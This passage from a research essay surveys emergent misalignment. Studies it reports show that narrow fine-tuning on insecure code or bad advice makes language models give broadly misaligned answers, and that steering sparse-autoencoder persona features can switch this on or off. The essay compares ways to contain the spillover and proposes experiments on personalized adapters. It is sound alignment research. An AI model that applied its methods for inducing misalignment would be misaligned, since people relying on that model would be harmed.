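OpenAI attributes the misalignment to a persona, a pattern of behaviour typical of some kind of person. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into many features, each active on relatively few inputs. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had increased markedly after training on incorrect answers. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see how the answers changed, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one is usually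 active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Weakening it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

OpenAI suggests that, on this account, one can predict spillover by asking what sort of person would do well at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Its follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that other features, some related to answering questions or giving advice, protect against misalignment. Many of these can realign a misaligned model, but weakening them in the original model makes it misbehave only to a limited extent.

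Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the centre tended to produce more harmful answers after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. They also found no general direction of misalignment that transferred from one fine-tuned model to another, and they found that the effects of fine-tuning were fundamentally different from those of a change in persona.

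The steering experiments are still hard to dismiss, because changing one feature in GPT-4o changed its answers. They show that the feature can control the behaviour, but not that training works by giving the model a character. Distance may be the more useful idea for developers, because they can calculate it before training and use it to help decide which other domains to check first.

Another proposal, the Piggyback Hypothesis, is that tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) shared by prompts in different domains carry the behaviour from one domain to another. The evidence on prompt format is consistent with this. When Betley and colleagues asked the model trained on insecure code to answer ordinary questions in a code format, the rate of misaligned answers rose significantly. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences produced by a language model instructed to be evil,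 and misalignment was strongest when a test question had the same wording around it as the training examples. But changing the format alters many tokens at once, so these tests don't show which tokens matter.

### What Zhang and colleagues measured

Zhang and colleagues looked at how training proceeds, what the model was like beforehand, and how the training prompts relate to the test prompts. They mainly used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, trained with LoRA.

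In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. To see whether they could avoid this, the researchers trained one model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. They looked for runs that fitted the data at least as well as another run but were better aligned. With 24 test questions, such runs appeared 10 to 19 points better on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest gain was about 4 points, so most of the apparent improvement had come from testing on too few questions.

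The original model's internal activity when reading a test question predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. So even before training, some questions were more likely than others to end up with misaligned answers, although which ones also depended on the training data.

Finally, fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity on training and test prompts in similar ways. The 128 main directions of change on training prompts could reconstruct the change on a test prompt with a similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed in ways more similar to them. Overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity in a middle layer of the network, but only 26% in the last layer. These results fit the calculation with the shared weight, in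 which a domain changes to the extent that it shares something with cars. They are correlations, though, and don't show that reducing the overlap would reduce the spillover.

### Keeping the change where it belongs

A developer can try to prevent spillover by mixing in examples from other domains where the model should behave as before. In the calculation with cars, suppose that the developer adds cooking examples that require no change. Cooking has its own weight, which can cancel the shared one, so training no longer has to leave $w_0$ at zero. The smallest set of changes that satisfies both requirements is $w_0 = 1/3$, $w_{\text{car}} = 2/3$ and $w_{\text{cook}} = -1/3$. Cooking is now fully protected, but travel, which was not in the mix, still shifts by 1/3. With $k$ protected domains, every unprotected one shifts by

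$$w_0 = \frac{1}{k+2},$$

which is 1/6 for four protected domains and 1/10 for eight. Mixing in data can therefore look like a complete success when the developer tests only the domains in the mix.

Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods for selective generalization, which means limiting the spillover from narrow training while keeping what the model learned. Each method could use only a small set of examples of good behaviour. In one test, they trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep it well behaved otherwise. Mixing these examples into the training data was not enough, because the model learned to behave well on them but not in general. Giving them enough weight to prevent misalignment made the model worse at the medical task it was being trained on. A more diverse set of examples worked better,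 and examples tended to limit misalignment most on the subjects closest to them in meaning.

Gradient projection is a more elaborate approach. At each training step, it calculates how the weights would have to change to improve the task and how they would have to change to improve the protected examples. It then removes from the task step $g$ the part that lies along the protected direction $a$:

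$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\,a.$$

A very small step of this kind leaves performance on the protected examples unchanged. When cooking is protected in the car calculation, this method gives the same weights as mixing in cooking data, so travel again shifts by 1/3.

The best method in Azarbal's comparison was a simpler one, a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}.$$

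Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Azarbal and colleagues calculated the divergence on the examples of good behaviour. The penalty outperformed more sophisticated methods, including gradient projection, but with every method, better alignment came with some loss of task performance.

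The clearest figures come from Kaczér and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples each. The table averages their results over the four datasets. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions count as spillover, while those in the training domain show that the model still learned the behaviour in the data. That behaviour is harmful here, but it stands in for any narrow change that a developer wants to keep. The last column comes from separate training on arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

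| Training method | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, training domain | Correct, altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on changed internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
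| 5% mixed-in data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| 5% mixed-in data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

The persona vector is the average difference between the model's internal activity when it gives evil answers and when it gives helpful ones. Adding the vector during training supplies the evil tendency, so training doesn't have to shift the weights as far in that direction. An inoculation prompt does the same by telling the model during training that it is a malicious assistant. This instruction accounts for the bad answers, much as the request for insecure code did in Betley's experiment. The prompt reduced spillover only modestly in this model but worked better in a larger one.

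Here the penalty on changed predictions nearly halved what the model learned in the training domain and prevented it from learning the altered arithmetic at all, while mixed-in data did very well. That seems to contradict Azarbal and colleagues, but the two groups used the same penalty in different places. Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the training data themselves, so it directly opposed any lesson that differed much from the original model's habits. Azarbal and colleagues calculated it on other data, where the developer wants no change. The mixed-in examples differed too, since Kaczér's came from a wide range of everyday requests. (Even Kaczér's penalty didn't always get in the way. On questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.)

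A strong persona vector reduced accuracy when Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the vector but fell to 38% with it.

Selecting which examples to mix in gave the best overall result. The researchers compared the probabilities that a normal model and several deliberately misaligned models gave to each candidate answer, and chose the answers to which the misaligned models gave much lower probabilities. To use this method for personal preferences, a developer would first need models that show the unwanted spillover. Getting such models may be feasible for a well-known fault such as excessive agreement, but it is much harder for an effect that is difficult to foresee, such as how a user's odd edits to cooking answers might change the model's drafts of their work e-mail.

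These percentages need some caution because each comes from a single training run, and spillover was measured with eight questions in three formats, the same small set that produced misleading differences in Zhang's tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

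Repairing a model afterwards may be less reliable than it first seemed. OpenAI reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to return the model trained on insecure code to 0% misalignment. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly rapid recovery in its own experiments largely reflected differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths were equal, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Prevention can also wear off. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's group found that a model trained with the penalty became broadly misaligned after very little further training without it. An assistant that learns from its user every week would presumably need the penalty each time.

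### Fine-tuning on one person's preferences

Fine-tuning a reward model on individual users' choices can also make it worse at other tasks. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this the personalization tax in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, which compares eight ways of learning personal preferences on three datasets. To measure it, they took a reward model that already judged the safety and reasoning of answers well, fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices, and tested the copies on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

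| Dataset | Comparisons | Users | Source of the choices | Comparisons with any disagreement | Safety and reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 53,000 | 6 | Simulated users with opposing tastes | 100% | Substantially worse |
| Reddit TL;DR | 179,000 | 5 | People | 49% | Largely stable |
| Personal-LLM | 333,000 | 8 | Existing reward models | 87% | Substantially worse |

The largest decline in safety and reasoning performance was about 20%. Dong and colleagues link the difference between datasets to how much users' preferences varied. The Reddit users mostly agreed about which summaries were better, so there was little for their personal models to learn beyond the shared one. The simulated users disagreed far more, and learning their preferences improved predictions but reduced safety and reasoning performance.

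This explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways. The only one with choices by real people showed hardly any decline, and it was also the only one confined to a single task, summarizing. The comparison therefore can't show whether strong disagreement, simulated choices or the range of topics caused the decline. It also can't show whether the model extended a user's preferences to safety questions or lost some of what it learned in earlier training. A reward model only scores answers, but if it scores unsafe ones too highly, an assistant trained to maximize its scores might write them.

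Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in their survey *Personalization Meets Safety* that fine-tuning on a user's data may gradually weaken safety behaviour, even when the data are benign. They base this warning on earlier work about fine-tuning for narrow tasks in general. However, they also cite an evaluation in seven sensitive domains in which giving models information about the user improved safety scores by 43.2%.

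Applying these findings to a gift or a few slips is an inference. The experiments on emergent misalignment typically used thousands of examples, nearly all with the same fault, and Dong's smallest dataset has 53,000 comparisons from six simulated users. A person's odd acts are few, mostly harmless, and mixed with many ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on the proportion of incorrect ones, which suggests that a small share of anomalous observations would have less effect.

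The effects of unrelated odd acts may also partly cancel out. If each of ten unrelated slips moves a shared weight by one unit in a random direction, the typical net movement is about three units, compared with ten if all the examples had the same fault. But the golf photos all push the model in the same direction, as do repeated presents for the same brother.

Training on very small datasets may also have broad effects. A developer with ten examples from a user may repeat them until the model reproduces them closely, and in Zhang's experiments a closer fit to the narrow data usually came with more misalignment elsewhere. In the vermilion experiment by Sun and colleagues, showing the model a single strange text three times was enough to cause spillover. Neither result involves a user's preferences, so the size of the risk is still unknown. Measuring it would require training one model on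 a few odd acts by one person and another without them, then comparing the two in other domains.

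## How to test whether domain-confined fine-tuning is more robust

Researchers would have to train confined and unconfined models on the same people's data, with and without the unusual acts, to test whether confinement reduces the damage those acts cause. No published study appears to have done this as of October 2026. The experiments on selective generalization and the personalization tax measured spillover, but they didn't vary the number of unusual acts in one person's data.

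The closest test is in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026), by Wang, Han and colleagues. They personalized language models on conversations in some domains and tested them in others, such as finance and food, using five examples from each new domain. They scored each method by its win rate, the percentage of its answers that an evaluator preferred to a reference answer. OPPU, an earlier method that trains a separate adapter for each user, had a win rate of 69.3% in the original domains and averaged 50.5% in five new ones. The win rate of Wang's method fell less, from about 79% to 73%. The main experiments show how personalization weakens outside the training domains. They included no planted anomalies, so they don't show how an error spreads from the training domains to others.

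### The versions to compare

Suppose each participant chooses between two answers for 50 cooking requests, and for another 50 requests about travel, work e-mail and other subjects. Every version of the assistant gets the same 100 choices. The global version trains one adapter on all of them and uses it for every request. The confined version trains a separate adapter for each domain, and a gate picks one when a request arrives. The partially pooled version has one adapter for all domains plus a small one for each, with a penalty that keeps the small ones near zero unless the evidence is strong. (Confinement by a penalty or by mixed-in data would need separate tests, since a result for gates may not hold for them.)

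Comparing the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning shows whether personalization helps at all. Comparing it with a memory-only version, which stores the 100 choices as text and retrieves some of them for each request, shows whether changing the weights was worthwhile.

The researchers then replace 1, 3 or 10 of the 50 cooking choices with anomalous ones and train again. Replacement keeps the amount of data constant, but it also removes genuine evidence. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reverses known preference labels in simulations and includes two models for comparison, one fitted to the correct labels and one fitted without the reversed comparisons. The difference between these two models shows the error due to missing evidence, and any further error comes from the false evidence.

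Wang and colleagues' method suggests how to set the penalty in the partially pooled version. It penalizes movement away from a shared starting point with a strength of

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{K}\,(1 + \alpha H),$$

where $K$ is the number of examples from the new domain, $H$ is the shared model's average uncertainty about the next word, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. With the same $H$, going from five examples to 50 cuts the penalty to a tenth. This protects against small samples but does less about gifts. $H$ is high when the model finds many continuations plausible, whereas a gift may contradict a prediction that the model made with confidence. In that case $H$ is low and the penalty is weaker.

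### What to measure

Let $E(m)$ be the error rate on new cooking requests after training with $m$ anomalous choices, and $E_0$ the untrained model's error rate. The test uses only choices that participants made for themselves. The gain from clean data and the damage from the anomalies are

$$G = E_0 - E(0), \qquad D(m) = E(m) - E(0).$$

The same subtraction on requests from other domains gives the damage elsewhere.

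Without the clean run, researchers could blame the anomalies for harm that personalization causes by itself. *Does Personalization Break Trust?* (2026) examines models that work out what a user wants a device to do. Fine-tuning an adapter on a few examples made the models worse at rejecting out-of-scope requests on all five datasets. The decline was smaller under a second scoring method, so some of the apparent harm came from how the rejections were scored. Researchers should therefore measure damage with more than one score.

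Recovery is the number of corrections a user must make before the error returns to within, say, one point of $E(0)$. Researchers should count corrections separately for each domain, because a user may have to correct a global model in several of them.

Researchers should also measure how much useful transfer confinement prevents. Some preferences should apply everywhere, such as a walnut allergy or a need for plain language. Researchers can include these only in the cooking data and then test whether the assistant respects them elsewhere. A perfectly confined adapter would transfer none of them. *PACIFIC* (2026) shows how much such transfer can matter. A language model answered questions about a user's preferences after seeing their preferences in other domains. It was right 46.25% of the time when those preferences reflected a mixture of personality traits, and 82.5% when they reflected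 the trait relevant to the question. The preferences were in the prompt, so these figures don't measure how much an adapter would transfer.

### Comparing methods at equal gain

A method that learns less also carries less over to other domains, so it can look more robust than it is. In Wang's results, the win rate of ordinary fine-tuning fell 14.7 points, from 42.6% in the original domains to 27.9% in the new ones, while OPPU's fell 18.8 points, from 69.3% to 50.5%. The smaller drop doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning is more robust, because it started from a much lower win rate and still did far worse than OPPU in the new domains.

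The remedy is to run each method at several strengths on clean data and compare the settings that produce the same gain in cooking. Suppose, as an invented example, that at its usual setting the global method gains 12 points in cooking and loses 2 elsewhere, while the confined method gains 6 and loses 0.6. If a weaker version of the global method also gains 6 points and loses 0.7, nearly all of the confined method's advantage came from learning less.

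Researchers should compare methods at equal gain rather than equal training time, because extra training can lower accuracy. In *Aplaud* (2026), a study of personal adapters, accuracy on one dataset fell from 78.6% after five passes through the data to 76.9% after ten. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), strengthening a personal adjustment also helped at first and then did harm. A method can therefore reach the same gain at two strengths, and researchers should use the lower one. They should keep that setting when they add the anomalies, because retuning could hide the damage they cause.

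The gain must also be specific to the user. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) reports that adapters trained independently for different users share a lot of structure. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the task rather than the user's preferences. Comparing the user's adapter with one trained on other people's choices would show how much.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They assume that ten of 50 cooking choices are anomalous, and that the strengths are set so the three trained versions have the same error in cooking on clean data. To keep the arithmetic simple, they also assume that these versions have equal error on clean data for ordinary requests outside cooking.

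| Version | Cooking error, clean data | Damage in cooking | Damage elsewhere | Error elsewhere on preferences that should carry over | Corrections to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 0 points | 0 points | 40% | 0 |
| Memory only | 33% | 2 points | 2 points | 34% | 10 |
| Global | 30% | 3 points | 2 points | 30% | 12 |
| Partially pooled | 30% | 4 points | 1 point | 33% | 13 |
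| Confined | 30% | 6 points | 0 points | 40% | 15 |

Confinement prevents all the damage outside cooking but doubles the damage within it, where the odd choices make up a larger share of the data. The confined version also needs three more corrections than the global one, although the user can make all of them in cooking.

Which version does the least damage overall depends on how often the user asks about cooking. If cooking makes up 20% of requests, the confined version is best, with average damage of 1.2 points against 1.6 for the partially pooled version and 2.2 for the global one. At 40%, the partially pooled version is best, with 2.2 points against 2.4 for both of the others. At 60%, the global version is best, with 2.6 points against 2.8 for the partially pooled version and 3.6 for the confined one.

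Lost transfer can reverse the first of these results. With 20% cooking requests, confinement has a 1-point advantage over global training. But on requests outside cooking that depend on a preference such as the walnut allergy, it makes ten more errors per hundred. If more than one in eight requests outside cooking depend on such a preference, the confined version makes more errors overall.

### Choices that could decide the result

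Researchers should fix the boundaries between domains before training. A request for a birthday menu could count as cooking, family life or party planning, and drawing the boundaries after seeing the results could make confinement look better than it is. Researchers should also repeat the test with a second set of boundaries, perhaps drawn by the participants. The gate must identify each request's domain without help, because giving it the correct domain would hide its mistakes.

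Planting anomalies lets researchers know exactly which choices are false, but how they plant them matters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on many people's ratings still performed close to its clean result when a quarter of the labels were random. It scored 0.804 on RewardBench, against 0.757 when half the labels were random. That doesn't show that a model of one person could withstand ten gifts among 50 choices, because gifts aren't random errors. Taking all the false choices from one other participant with different tastes would imitate gifts better. For slips, *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) offers a more varied method than randomly reversing choices. Its simulated users judge short-sightedly, choose somewhat randomly, make outright mistakes, skip some questions and declare some ties.

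Natural anomalies are more realistic but harder to identify. Researchers could ask participants which of their past choices they made for someone else, then retrain the model without those choices, much like the deletion tests on Chatbot Arena votes. Participants will forget some of these choices, and a model would score higher for predicting any that remain in the test set.

The distance between domains affects both spillover and useful transfer. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryCD*, gave language models a person's Amazon reviews from some product categories and asked them to predict that person's ratings in another. GPT-5's average error on home and kitchen products fell from 0.43 points on a five-point scale with no reviews to 0.30 with the person's electronics reviews. Book reviews helped much less. A test that trained on book reviews and evaluated only on kitchenware might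 therefore find little useful transfer for confinement to block. The models in this study read the reviews in a prompt, so trained adapters may behave differently.

Researchers can choose test domains using Wang and colleagues' distance measure. The distance is 1 minus the similarity between the test domain's average conversation embedding and that of the most similar training domain. Food, the most distant test domain in one of their two datasets, has a distance of about 0.70. A fair test would include near, intermediate and distant domains.

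Results also vary between users and between training runs for the same user. If the damage has a standard deviation of 8 points between users and 4 between runs (invented figures again), training adapters for 100 users three times each estimates the average damage with a standard error of 0.83 points. Training one adapter for each of 300 users takes the same number of runs and lowers the standard error to 0.52. Most runs should therefore go to additional users, with repeated runs for a few of them to measure the variation between runs.

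### People who change their own answers

A person may not give the same answer twice, which limits how accurate any preference model can appear. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) measured this with computer scientists who used an AI system to write research reports. For each query, the system proposed actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user picked the ones they wanted. Nineteen people made 8,103 such decisions over five weeks. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their earlier queries.

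The researchers treated users' later choices as predictions of their earlier ones and scored them with macro-F1, which averages how well predictions identify the wanted and the unwanted actions. The users scored 0.672 overall, with individual scores ranging from 0.434 to 0.945. GPT-5, working from each user's past selections, scored 0.664 on the same queries. Random guessing scored about 0.50 on the main test set.

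A model could exceed the users' average, since some users changed their choices for reasons that a model could have known. One user first wanted a report to begin by defining fall detection because the definitions suited the intended audience, but later rejected them as unnecessary for someone who already knew what a fall was. GPT-5 and the users also made different errors, despite their similar averages. GPT-5 predicted some inconsistent users' choices better than those users had themselves, but it did badly on some very consistent users, where it could still improve.

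Inconsistency makes damage look smaller too. Assume that each recorded answer to a two-way question matches the person's settled preference with probability $a$, independently each time. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

If people repeat 80% of their answers, $a$ is about 0.89, and even a perfect model of their settled preferences would appear only 89% accurate. Any difference between two models is multiplied by $2a - 1$, which is 0.77 here, so 6 points of real damage would appear as 4.6. If people repeat only 60% of their answers, the same damage would appear as 2.7 points. Researchers should therefore ask participants to answer part of the test again, preferably within a week or two, because over five months some answers change through real changes of mind as well as slips.

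*DRACULA* also shows that 50 observations of a user may add little. GPT-5 scored 0.683 on the main test with a user's whole history in its prompt, 0.641 with 50 random items from that history, and 0.614 with 1,000 examples drawn from all users. The 50 personal items improved the score by only 0.027 over the general examples, and each score had a standard error of about 0.02, so a study of this size couldn't measure the effect of one unusual choice among the 50.

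### Which data could support the test

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) has far more participants: 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored 68,371 replies. Because the ratings are people's own judgments, PRISM is useful for training the shared starting point of a personalized model, but it has too few ratings from each person. Participants scored up to four replies to the opening message of a conversation and two replies to each later one. If every possible pair of replies to the same message counts as a choice, each person made at most about 45 choices on average, before researchers set any aside for testing. Many of those pairs also reuse the same scores.

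PRISM also doesn't divide neatly into domains. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on anything, two on their values and two on a controversial subject, and let them choose the topics. Six conversations per person don't provide enough data about cooking and several other subjects. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that their rating scale adds noise to each person's scores, but they describe no second round of ratings to measure it.

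*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in three domains: arts, lifestyle and society. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer in each pair to meet a user's stated requirements and the other to violate them. Human reviewers confirmed that the answers differed mainly in that respect. The most accurate reward model was 75.94% accurate in its best domain. The benchmark is a good test of whether a model recognizes personal requirements, but it has only one question per user, so it can't provide 50 training choices for anyone or show whether an error about one person spreads from one domain to another.

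Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy led to better answers, by ranking six reward models on both measures. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model. These correlations are weak, though higher than those for two earlier benchmarks. A test of confinement should therefore examine the answers an assistant writes as well as the choices it predicts.

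*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger set of 8,298 test cases, but outside raters judged what would suit invented users. Data on one person in several domains are scarce. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025), whose method generates adapters from user profiles, lists this as a limitation because its data mostly cover one task per user.

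*MemoryCD* comes closest to providing suitable data for this test. It uses data from real Amazon customers with long histories, and four product categories share enough customers for tests across domains. Some reviews may mention that the product was a gift, so researchers could search the text for these natural anomalies. However, the data are product reviews, not choices between an assistant's answers, and nobody has labelled the gifts. Researchers could use *MemoryCD* for a first trial, but a proper test of an assistant would probably require new data from several hundred people.

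### What different results would mean

The results would support confinement only if, at equal gain, it did less damage outside cooking than global training does. This benefit would also have to outweigh any extra damage within cooking and any lost transfer, weighted by how often people make each kind of request. The benefit should appear even when only one or three of the 50 choices are anomalous. If it appeared only with ten, confinement might protect against a shared account but not against an isolated gift.

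The claim would fail if the confined version made at least as many errors overall as the global one, even if it kept the damage in one domain. It would also fail if confinement reduced the damage in other domains by less than a threshold researchers had set beforehand, perhaps half a point. An estimated reduction of 1 point with a margin of error of 2 points would be inconclusive. If partial pooling did better than both versions, it would be worth limiting spillover between domains but not eliminating it.

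Confinement might also help only in some domains. Based on the pooling threshold, for example, it could work for jokes but fail for food restrictions. Researchers should name the domains where they expect a benefit before they see the results. If they test ten domains separately at the usual 5% significance level, and confinement has no effect in any, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.
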